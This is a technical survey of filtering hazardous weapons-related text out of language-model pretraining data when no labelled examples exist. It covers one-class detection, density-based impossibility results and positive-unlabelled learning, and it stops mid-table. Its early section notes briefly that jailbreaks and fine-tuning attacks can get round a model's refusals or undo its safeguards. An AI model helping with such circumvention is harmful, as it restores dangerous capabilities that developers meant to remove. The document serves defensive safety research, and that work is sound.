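# Detecting rare hazardous content in training corpora without labelled examples

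## Screening a training corpus when no examples of the target exist

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of selected documents from the pretraining corpus, the text on which a developer first trains a language model. The corpus consists largely of web pages, and the model learns from it by predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model gets most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, tax law and weapons from this corpus. A safety filter looks for and removes hazardous content, meaning text that would materially help someone cause mass harm, before the model can learn from it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists such filtering as one of five current safeguard practices.

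The usual filter scores every document for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold, removes the documents that score above it and trains on the rest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) applied this method at the AI company Anthropic to text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a small language model as the scorer. A corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so the computation needed for each score matters. To reduce it, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) started with a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence flags a document or sends it to a further check. More than nine in ten documents contained too few of the listed terms to need a further check. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then scored the remainder, and the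 filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

### Why remove text before training

A developer could also train on everything and deal with the dangerous knowledge afterwards. The simplest way is to teach the finished model to refuse, but the knowledge remains, and users get at it with jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round the refusal) or fine-tuning (a short further round of training). Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge by adjusting the finished model's internal workings. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, classes both unlearning and data filtering as ways of limiting a model's capabilities.

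Unlearning has a poor record, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from many attempts that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text chosen to restore the missing knowledge. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters.

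How durable a filter appears, however, depends on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the corpus of a one-billion-parameter model and measured how much medical fine-tuning the model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. It needed about 0.1 million tokens. Adding a standard unlearning method on top of the filter raised this to only 0.15 million, while training the model against some of the removed documents during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. Predicting medical prose as well as a small model does may well be easier than answering questions on specialist virology, so these results do not refute those of O'Brien and colleagues, but they make it hard to call filtering durable without specifying what it is durable against.

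Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can restore hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. They add that a provider that keeps the model on its own servers can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, when a pretraining filter can no longer help. A filter also does nothing about knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. They reply that a person who can search for the passage gains little from the model. *Position* (2026), an essay that warns that safety methods can become tools for censors, accepts that a model cannot produce information absent from pretraining unless someone teaches it that information later or supplies it in context.

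The developer has to get filtering right the first time. If they discover after training that they missed a hazardous document, they must either train the model again or use the weaker methods just described.

### Why the examples are missing

An early forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, treated detection as the easy part: fine-tune a small language model to recognise the offending text. The author had cybersecurity in mind, where public examples are plentiful. But fine-tuning a classifier takes labelled examples, and for weapons of mass harm a developer may have none. (A document of the kind sought, here a hazardous one, is a *positive*; every other document is benign.)

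Some of the material is secret. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page. Anthropic had to work around this secrecy when it built a classifier for nuclear topics with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency could share a list of warning signs and some example prompts, which the company used to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the synthetic weapons queries with no false alarms. On live traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, the kind of ambiguous case that Anthropic says synthetic data rarely capture. This classifier screens conversations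 rather than training text, but developers of corpus filters face the same shortage of real examples.

Holding material that is not secret can also be illegal. Section 58 of the United Kingdom's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, possess or view information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and the *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* specifies that this includes journalism and academic research. Data cleaning by a company is not on that list, although the list is expressly open-ended.

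Collecting examples is also dangerous, because an organized, expert-checked collection of the most hazardous documents on the internet is what an attacker would most want to steal. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for not building one, and O'Brien and colleagues left the text their filters removed out of their public release.

Expert labelling is expensive even for milder material. Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions and cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Documents are longer than exam questions, and few people are qualified to judge them.

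The rarer hazardous documents are, the more an expert has to read to find them. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, an expert reading at random will read an average of 10,000 documents for each hazardous one found. Keyword search is faster, but it finds only documents that contain the keywords, so the sample reflects what the searcher expected.

Some threats have no documents yet. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could raise biological risk, by widening access to known threats and by opening up new areas of biology. Nobody can assemble a sample of documents for the new areas, and a filter trained only on known threats offers no assurance that it would detect threats from them.

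### Counting hits and misses

Four quantities describe how well a filter works. The counts below belong to an invented corpus of one million documents.

| | Hazardous | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and removed | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Kept for training | 20 | 998,980 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

*Prevalence*, written π and also called the class prior, is the share of documents in the corpus that are hazardous, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, here 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 8%. *Misses*, or false negatives, are the hazardous documents that stay in the corpus, here 20. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, here 20%. Accuracy is useless at this prevalence because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% of documents correctly.

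A lower threshold raises recall but reduces precision. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter for the higher recall. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well with a low threshold, given enough training computation to make up for the lost text.

The developer can estimate precision by having experts read some of the flagged documents. Recall is much harder to estimate because the 20 missed documents are somewhere among 999,000 kept documents. Sources disagree about how much these misses matter. The forum post assumed that models learn slowly enough from single examples for a moderately low false-negative rate to be sufficient. Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently might pick up the unwanted capability from just a few mislabelled examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) responds to the problem of labelling errors with an alternative method,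 which confines the unwanted knowledge to a reserved set of the model's parameters during training and sets those parameters to zero afterwards.

### Five situations, by the labels at hand

In ordinary classification the developer has labelled examples of both classes. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the data as a mixture,

f(x) = π f₊(x) + (1 − π) f₋(x),

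where x stands for the features of a document, f₊ for the distribution of positives, f₋ for that of benign documents and f for the corpus as a whole (they write α for π). With samples from both f₊ and f₋, a classifier can learn the boundary between them directly.

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning does not require benign labels. The learner gets some labelled positives and an unlabelled sample in which any document may belong to either class. Bekker and Davis give the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases, though a patient with no diagnosis of a disease may still have it. Many PU methods also require the class prior.

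A developer who has no hazardous examples can train a one-class method, also known as novelty detection, on benign text alone. The method learns what ordinary text looks like and flags text that differs from it. Because it isn't trained to recognize harm, it may score a page of medieval Latin as high as a weapons protocol.

If a developer has only an unlabelled corpus, treating all of it as benign and applying a one-class method would include the hazardous documents in the method's model of normal text. Bekker and Davis call the assumption that all unlabelled examples are negative the simplest and most naive in the field. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, it would mislabel very few documents, but those are the ones the filter is meant to find.

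The remaining possibility is to use substitute positives, which stand in for real hazardous documents and are either machine-written or taken from a milder related topic. Chen and colleagues had no labelled data for testing their classifiers, so they had a language model without the usual refusals write answers to WMDP questions. Those questions are themselves substitutes, since Li and colleagues wrote them about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of what they actually feared. Their one check on this choice used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That supports WMDP as a measure of what a model knows, but the check did not test whether a filter built from such material would recognise the dangerous documents.

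Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, as usually defined, needs labelled positives. A developer who has no labelled examples of the target must either treat benign text as the labelled class or use substitutes for the missing examples.

The mathematics permits the exchange of roles. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) describes the data as unlabelled examples plus labelled ones from a single class, and which class that is makes no formal difference. It makes a large practical one. Subtract the benign distribution from the mixture above and the result is

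f(x) − f₋(x) = π (f₊(x) − f₋(x)).

Comparing the unlabelled corpus with known benign text multiplies the difference between hazardous and benign text by π, the fraction of the corpus that is hazardous. If π is 0.0001, the difference appears ten thousand times smaller than it is. Using substitutes for the missing hazardous examples avoids this reduction, but the comparison then measures how the substitutes differ from benign text, and it is unknown at the outset how much of that difference carries over to real hazardous text.

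### Text that serves both sides

Hazardous documents also resemble benign ones. Dual-use content, which includes much expert virology, serves both legitimate work and misuse. Topic overlap is the degree to which hazardous and benign documents share subjects, vocabulary and style. Where overlap is high, a one-class method cannot distinguish a hazardous paper from others in its field, and a blocklist containing the word "pathogen" flags the whole field. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem in unlearning, where their method kept general biology largely intact but removed introductory virology along with the hazardous knowledge. Commenters on the forum post argued over whether a model ignorant of attacks would write insecure code. The poster replied that safe programming and offensive hacking draw on quite different knowledge, which amounts to a claim that overlap is low. Chen and colleagues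 leave open how far it is possible to target only harmful information. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions as their target instead of drawing their own line between acceptable and unacceptable text.

No single kind of study can establish whether a filter built without examples of its target works. Theory can show whether benign text, with or without the unlabelled corpus, contains enough information to find the positives, and under which assumptions. Sampling statistics give the number of kept documents that someone must read before claiming that few misses remain. Benchmarks measure actual recall, because the experimenter knows which texts are the odd ones, but those texts are seldom dangerous. Experiments with substitute positives can show whether a classifier recognises anything beyond the substitutes, and tests on reworded text can show whether it has learned content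 or only phrasing. Comparing the judgements of several experts shows whether they agree on what the filter should detect. Only training runs can measure how much a model learns from the documents that a filter misses, and without that measurement nobody can say whether a recall of 80%, or of 99%, is good enough.

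## What theory says about detecting hazards from benign text alone

A one-class method must convert a document into a vector x, a list of numbers, before it can score how far the document departs from benign text. Many of the possible failures of one-class filtering arise in this conversion. The oldest approach is to count words, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words turns every document into a list of 50,000 counts. *One-class Text Classification with Neural Networks* (Hu, 2021) describes the move from counts and hand-made features to embeddings, which are shorter vectors that a neural network produces after training on a large body of text. Ideally, similar texts lie close together in the resulting feature space.

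### From vector to score

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fit a sphere around the known class, here the benign documents. The sphere should be small but hold most of them. For n benign documents x₁ to xₙ, the method chooses a centre c and a radius R that

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which document i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and C is the penalty weight for leaving documents outside the sphere. The filter flags a new document if it falls outside the sphere.

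Users of the method normally set C to 1/(νn), where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training documents outside the sphere. Chang, Lee and Lin give an equivalent form of the problem in which each training document has a weight between 0 and C, and the weights add up to one. A document outside the sphere has the full weight of 1/(νn), so at most νn documents can be outside.

The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a flat boundary instead of a sphere. It looks for the plane that separates the benign documents from the origin of the space by the widest margin:

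minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·xᵢ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the vector perpendicular to the plane and ρ is the plane's offset. The filter flags a document if w·x is less than ρ, and ν has the same role as before. A plain sphere or plane would fit text badly, so both methods usually use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two documents as if they had first been mapped into a space with more dimensions. This lets the boundary in the original space bend around irregular clusters.

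Schölkopf and colleagues aim to guarantee that a new ordinary document falls outside the region with probability at most ν. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about recall. With ν at 0.001, a developer who screens 100 million benign documents should expect up to about 100,000 false alarms, whether the corpus also holds ten thousand hazardous documents or none. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, make the general point that a sample of one class can be used to estimate errors on that class only.

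Other scores use density instead of a boundary. A density method estimates f₋(x), the density of benign text at x, and flags every document where it is below a threshold λ. The region where the density exceeds λ is called a density level set. A developer might choose λ so that this region holds 95% of benign text. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) observe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. The level set is the one with the smallest volume.

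Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance r from a document to its k-th nearest neighbour among n benign documents. In d dimensions, the density of benign documents near that document is roughly k/(nVrᵈ), where V is the volume of a ball of radius one, so a larger distance means a lower density.

A language model trained on benign text can also supply a score without any separate vector. Its loss on a document of T tokens is

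−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average surprise at each token given the ones before it. Text that the model predicts badly gets a high score.

### Unusual text and hazardous text

These scores all measure how unusual a document is under benign text, although the support vector methods estimate where benign text lies rather than how dense it is there. A developer who knew both distributions should instead rank documents by the ratio f₊(x)/f₋(x), the density of hazardous text over that of benign text. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking catches more hazardous documents at the same false-alarm rate. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) applies the lemma to this problem. One-class methods use only benign text, so they have information about only the denominator of this ratio.

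Ranking by 1/f₋(x) gives the right order if f₊ is constant, meaning that hazardous documents are spread evenly over the feature space. Le Lan and Dinh credit Bishop with interpreting density scoring this way, as a ratio with a uniform distribution of anomalies. The ranking also works if hazardous documents lie where benign text is so rare that f₋ largely determines the ratio f₊/f₋. Otherwise, leaving out f₊ can put documents in the wrong order.

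Suppose the invented corpus of one million documents, 100 of them hazardous, contains four kinds of text. One kind covers a rare hobby, such as the notation of church bell-ringers. Another consists of the hazardous protocols, which read like ordinary chemistry, so their vectors fall inside the region that chemistry occupies.

| Kind of text | Share of corpus | Documents | Volume occupied | Benign documents per unit of volume |
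|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common web prose | 98.89% | 988,900 | 1,000 | 989 |
| Ordinary chemistry | 1.00% | 10,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Rare harmless hobby | 0.10% | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Hazardous protocol | 0.01% | 100 | 1, within chemistry | 500 |

The last column is the density that a perfect one-class method would learn. The method flags all 1,000 bell-ringer documents first, then chemistry and the protocols, which are tied at 500. To catch every protocol, the developer has to remove 11,100 documents, including all the chemistry, for a precision of 0.9%. If they stop halfway through the tied documents, they catch about half the protocols, the same as if they had drawn from those tied documents at random.

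If the protocols are instead in an empty part of the space, the benign density there is zero and the same method flags them before anything else. If they are spread evenly over all 1,040 units of volume, about 0.1 to a unit, the bell-ringers' region is the best place to look, because each unit there has only 50 benign documents. The benign text is identical in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from it which case applies.

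Khan and Madden report that the sphere method rejects ordinary objects from sparse regions when the known class varies a lot in density. They also relay a criticism that the support vector methods assume abnormal cases lie near the origin.

When the training data contain only one class, it is hard to know how tightly to draw the boundary around it. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) scatter artificial outliers uniformly around the known class and estimate the volume inside the boundary from the share of outliers that the classifier accepts. Khan and Madden put the practical limit of this method at about 30 dimensions, far fewer than most text embeddings have. Using uniform outliers also means assuming that hazards are spread evenly.

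Low density also differs from rarity, because rare data can be as dense as common data. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image of mostly near-black pixels, with a few white ones and a very few of one dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the density method flags the grey ones. The white pixels are almost identical in colour, while the near-black ones are spread over a thousand times the volume of colour space, so the two groups have the same density. In text, a rare kind of document with rigid wording could likewise be dense enough to pass as ordinary.

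### Perfect models still fail

One might hope that these are problems of poor estimation, which more data and larger models would cure. Le Lan and Dinh assume a perfect density model and show that the trouble remains. Suppose an invertible function g turns each vector x into another vector g(x). No information is lost, but the density changes:

density at g(x) = density at x ÷ |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g and its determinant measures how much g stretches the space around x. Stretching thins documents out and squeezing packs them together.

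In the example, a second embedding might stretch the chemistry region from 20 units to 400 and shrink the bell-ringing region to one. Chemistry now has 25 documents per unit and bell-ringing 1,000, so the filter flags chemistry and the protocols first. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a developer could obtain essentially any ranking this way. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, rescaling a single coordinate gives an invertible change of representation under which the density at each point equals that score. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of representation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder so that its vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution therefore does not prevent the problem.

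Le Lan and Dinh argue that there is no reason to trust densities computed on ordinary representations, because the processing steps that produce those representations were not chosen for finding anomalies. This concern applies even though nobody would build an encoder to hide hazards and, as they concede, practitioners rarely tamper with inputs in this way.

The proofs assume continuous inputs and a density above zero everywhere. They apply more naturally to embeddings than to a language model's loss, because relabelling a discrete set of texts leaves their probabilities unchanged. For text, Le Lan and Dinh argue by analogy that tokenization, the merging of word forms and even the choice of language are arbitrary and affect the probabilities. The analogy is plausible for loss per token, because the average loss falls when a tokenizer cuts a long chemical name into many pieces and the later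 pieces are easy to guess.

Zhang and colleagues prove a different impossibility result. They consider any test that scores each input separately and flags it based on that score, even if the test uses exact knowledge of the ordinary distribution. If different inputs can have the same score, some other distribution produces the same spread of scores, and the test does no better than chance against it. The proof constructs this distribution by shifting probability among inputs with equal scores. This is a worst-case result because it allows anomalies to follow any distribution. The protocols in the example are a mild case of it. They have the same score as ordinary chemistry, so the filter does no better than chance at identifying which chemistry documents are hazardous.

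A better model of benign text can even be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image model as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly, and trained a second model on 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted the data less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the first, but was slightly better at separating the first model's samples from photographs of celebrities, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random ordinary item as more ordinary than a random anomalous one; 0.5 is guessing.) This can happen only if the two distributions overlap, in which case every test makes some errors.

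If normal and anomalous data do not overlap, a perfect density model detects every anomaly, because it assigns anomalies a density of zero. Zhang and colleagues think there is usually no overlap with images, and they blame the known failures on the models. For example, models trained on pictures of clothing assign higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on animals and vehicles assign higher likelihood to house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. This worked on many of the difficult image pairs, but results varied drastically between models. Zhang and colleagues show that the test is still no better than chance whenever likelihood alone is no better than chance.

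Their explanation in terms of modelling error offers little reassurance to someone who wants to use a language model's loss to detect hazards. They imagine a million equally likely ordinary items and 100 anomalous ones that should have probability zero. A model that wrongly assigns one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the anomalies makes each of them more likely than any ordinary item. Its average loss on ordinary items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, a change that a developer monitoring the loss on held-out benign text would never notice.

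Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions are fully separate, since the slightest random noise makes them overlap, and Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption is untestable. If the wording alone determines whether a document is hazardous, no exact text is both hazardous and benign, so the two sets of texts are separate by definition. But an encoder that compresses texts into vectors can map a hazardous protocol and a harmless one to the same point.

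### When a benign sample is enough

Separation is not sufficient. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to recognise inputs from an unseen distribution. They call the problem learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable within the chosen family of classifiers as the sample of ordinary data grows. This must hold for every pair of ordinary and anomalous distributions under consideration.

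Detection from benign text alone fails when the distributions of benign and hazardous text overlap. A filter can avoid misses by flagging everything or false alarms by flagging nothing, but it can't avoid both. The best compromise depends on how many hazardous documents lie in the overlap, and a benign sample contains no information about that. Fang and colleagues prove that one-class detection with standard neural networks is unlearnable if even one possible pair of benign and hazardous distributions overlaps.

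Even when benign and hazardous text do not overlap, detecting hazards from benign text alone is provably unlearnable for many ordinary families of classifiers, including some simple enough to guarantee success when labelled examples of both classes are available. A large enough neural network can learn the task if and only if the feature space contains a finite number of points. Text of limited length meets this condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4699 possible documents of 1,000 tokens, so a method that relies on having seen nearly every benign one is of no use.

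*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUC, so ranking documents instead of choosing a threshold doesn't avoid them. The paper concludes that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

The definition of learnability requires one sample size to work for every distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes this by letting the required sample size depend on the distribution. Even then, separation between benign and hazardous text doesn't guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Any finite benign sample is compatible with infinitely many arrangements of benign and hazardous text in the gaps between its documents.

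The problem becomes learnable if every hazardous document lies more than some fixed distance τ from all benign text. A detector can then keep any document within τ of a known benign one and flag everything else. It never misses a hazardous document, and false alarms decline as the benign sample grows. Fang and colleagues had already found nearest-neighbour detection reliable for such well-separated classes, under further conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain another positive result for separate distributions if the density of either one changes smoothly. When the benign density is the smooth one, this works because any point where it is appreciable must have benign text all around it.

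Covering a region ten times as wide as τ in 100 dimensions could take a sample on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ documents if benign text filled the region. It probably doesn't, since real text occupies a small part of most embedding spaces, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable structure may be why detectors do reasonably well in practice. A harder problem for a safety filter is that the distance τ may not exist. The protocols in the example lie among ordinary chemistry text, so the procedure would keep them. Fang and colleagues note that classes with similar meaning or style may well overlap, and they leave the theory of such cases open.

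### Choosing a representation that separates hazards

The natural response is to use a better representation. Garov and Chaudhuri give the vectors of a suitably trained neural network as one example of a space where ordinary and anomalous data are generally separated. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* supports this. The image models it examines failed because they had learned correlations between neighbouring pixels that are common to all sorts of pictures, and changes to their architecture could push them towards the meaning of the image. A text encoder that responded to a procedure's purpose rather than its vocabulary might move the protocols out of the chemistry region, and a simple distance would then find them.

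This is a good reply, but it concedes that benign text is not enough. Someone has to choose the encoder, and preferring one that responds to purpose relies on a belief about what hazardous documents are like. Le Lan and Dinh hold that nobody can say which representations suit density methods without prior knowledge, for instance of how the anomalies are distributed. They recommend making that knowledge explicit by dividing the density of ordinary data by that of a chosen background distribution, which they call "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". This ratio does not change under an invertible change of representation. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend such ratios as a principled method rather than a patch for a broken one.

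The requirement that the reply concedes may be easy to meet. A developer who could never lawfully hold a weapons protocol can still describe in general terms the documents that worry them, and may be able to use that description to choose or train an encoder. A general-purpose encoder might even separate hazardous documents from benign ones by luck. But the lack of examples still makes testing difficult, because checking that an encoder separates the hazards requires hazardous documents or substitutes for them.

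### Hidden positives in the benign sample

All of this assumes that the training sample is benign. If the developer draws it from the unfiltered corpus, the method learns the mixture f(x) instead of f₋(x), and each hazardous document in the sample makes similar text look more ordinary. In the example, the 100 protocols share their unit of volume with 500 chemistry documents, so that unit holds 600 documents in the whole corpus, while each of the other chemistry units holds 500. A method trained on the whole corpus therefore ranks the protocols as less unusual than ordinary chemistry, and flags 10,500 harmless documents before the first hazardous one.

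Contamination makes detection worse even when the representation is good. If the protocols occupy an otherwise empty unit, a clean sample gives that unit a density of zero, but the contaminated sample gives it 100. That is twice the density of the bell-ringers, so the bell-ringers again rank first. Copies are particularly harmful, because the nearest neighbour of a repeated document is a copy of itself, and a language model trained on the copies predicts the text more easily. Removing duplicates before fitting helps with exact copies.

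Tax and Duin designed their sphere to tolerate outliers in the training set through the slack terms ξᵢ, which work well for a few isolated strays. But the sphere can exclude all the hidden positives only if ν is at least as large as their share of the sample, which the developer doesn't know. At a prevalence of 0.01%, ν could easily be large enough, but the sphere might still exclude other sparse text, such as writing about bell-ringing, instead of the positives. The overlap theorem of Fang and colleagues also suggests that contamination makes detection difficult, since a contaminated sample overlaps with the hazardous distribution by construction.

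The developer could instead fit the method to a sample from trusted sources, such as school textbooks and an encyclopaedia. This sample would contain fewer hazards, but it would also lack much harmless text, and the filter would flag whatever the sources leave out. Experts could vet a sample of the web itself, which would preserve the web's variety, but they would have to read every document in the sample. Besides fitting a boundary to the vetted sample, the developer could compare it with the unlabelled corpus and look for content that is more common in the corpus, as positive-unlabelled methods do.

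## What theory says about positive-unlabelled learning

Comparing a vetted benign sample with the unlabelled corpus is positive-unlabelled learning with the classes swapped. The algebra is the same either way, but it is easier to follow if we start with labelled positives.

### When the labelled positives are a random sample

Suppose experts have labelled 20 of the 100 hazardous documents in the invented corpus of one million, leaving the other 80 among the unlabelled documents. The developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate the 20 from everything else, but it will estimate the probability that a document is labelled, which is lower than the probability that the document is hazardous.

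Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to convert one probability into the other if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Let y = 1 if a document is hazardous and s = 1 if it has a label. The assumption is that every hazardous document has the same chance c of having a label, whatever its features x:

p(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c.

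Only hazardous documents have labels, so p(s = 1 | x) is p(y = 1 | x) multiplied by c, and therefore

p(y = 1 | x) = p(s = 1 | x) / c.

Here c is 0.2. In the earlier example, the 100 protocols shared their part of the feature space with 500 chemistry documents, so an ideal classifier gives each of these 600 documents a 20/600 (3.3%) chance of having a label. Dividing by 0.2 gives 16.7%, the true share of hazardous documents among them.

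Dividing every score by the same constant c leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a developer who only wants a ranking can skip this step. Estimating prevalence does require c, because prevalence is the labelled share of the corpus divided by c. In the example, this is 20 per million divided by 0.2, or 100 per million.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labelled positives held out of training. Their proof that this works assumes that p(y = 1 | x) is 1 for every labelled document, meaning that no benign document looks like a labelled one. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call this assumption unrealistic. It fails in the example, where the average output is 0.033. The developer would take this as c and conclude that the corpus has 600 hazardous documents, because the estimate counts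 all the neighbouring chemistry as hazardous.

The correction works well when the classes barely overlap. Elkan and Noto tested it on 2,453 records from a specialised protein database and 4,906 records from a general one, 348 of which belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained on all the true labels had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.947. Dividing by c gave 0.931, and a variant that counts each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative gave 0.942. The hidden positives made up 7% of the unlabelled records, a much higher prevalence than that of hazardous text.

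### Measuring error without benign labels

Elkan and Noto's correction adjusts a classifier after training. Another approach changes the quantity that training minimises. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for document x. The filter flags a document if its score is positive. A loss function gives the penalty for each score, depending on whether the document is hazardous or benign. The simplest penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The method uses four average penalties, given here for the invented filter that caught 80 of 100 hazardous documents and flagged 920 benign ones.

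| Symbol | Averaged over | Penalty for | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| R₊⁺ | hazardous documents | keeping a document | 0.20 |
| R₊⁻ | hazardous documents | flagging a document | 0.80 |
| R₋⁻ | benign documents | flagging a document | 0.00092 |
| Rᵤ⁻ | the whole corpus | flagging a document | 0.001 |

The risk of the classifier is its average penalty over the corpus when every document has its true label:

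R(g) = π R₊⁺ + (1 − π) R₋⁻.

The developer cannot compute R₋⁻ directly without benign labels. But the corpus is a mixture of the two classes, so Rᵤ⁻ = π R₊⁻ + (1 − π) R₋⁻. Substituting this into the risk gives

R(g) = π R₊⁺ + Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻.

Every term now comes from labelled positives or the unlabelled corpus. For the invented filter, the sum is 0.00002 + 0.001 − 0.00008 = 0.00094, which matches its 20 misses and 920 false alarms per million documents. This estimate is unbiased when computed from random samples, meaning its average over repeated samples is the true risk.

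It can still go badly wrong in training. A flexible neural network can memorise the labelled positives, scoring them very high and everything else low. Then Rᵤ⁻ is close to zero while R₊⁻ is large, and the difference Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻ becomes negative, although it is supposed to estimate (1 − π) R₋⁻, which cannot be. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace a negative difference with zero:

R̃(g) = π R₊⁺ + max{0, Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻}.

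When the difference becomes negative on a batch of training examples, their algorithm takes a step that pushes it back up. In one demonstration, they trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased estimate, the network's error on new digits stopped improving and ended higher than with ordinary training on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The non-negative estimate gave the lowest final error of the three. Tests on four benchmarks, including one of newsgroup posts, confirmed that the non-negative estimate prevents this overfitting.

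The method needs the prevalence, π, as an input, and all four benchmarks had a prevalence between 40% and 50%. Kiryo and colleagues tested values up to 20% away from the true one and found that setting π too low hurt results more than setting it too high.

When hazards are rare, minimising risk can favour a useless filter. In the example, a filter that flags nothing has a risk of 0.0001, about a ninth of the 0.00094 above. The developer therefore has to weight misses much more heavily than false alarms, or fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and minimise misses within that limit.

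### Exchanging the roles

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, fix the false-alarm rate, and they start from labelled benign examples. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the benign sample from the unlabelled corpus, as if these were the two classes. To see why this can find hazardous documents, divide the mixture f(x) = π f₊(x) + (1 − π) f₋(x) by the benign density:

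f(x)/f₋(x) = 1 − π + π f₊(x)/f₋(x).

The right-hand side increases with f₊/f₋, the ratio that gives the best possible ranking, so ranking documents by how over-represented their kind is in the corpus gives the same order. This holds wherever the hazardous documents lie and for any π above zero, so the developer does not need to know π.

The gain over one-class methods can be large. In the example, the protocols' region contains 600 corpus documents, of which 500 are benign, so f/f₋ is 1.2 there and 0.9999 everywhere else. With exact densities, the developer could catch every protocol by removing those 600 documents, at a precision of 17%, whereas the one-class method had to remove 11,100. Blanchard and colleagues recommend their approach when anomalies lie among dense ordinary data, as they do here.

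The example has a prevalence of one in 10,000. At lower prevalence the signal almost disappears.

| f₊/f₋ | f/f₋ if π is one in 10,000 | f/f₋ if π is one in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|
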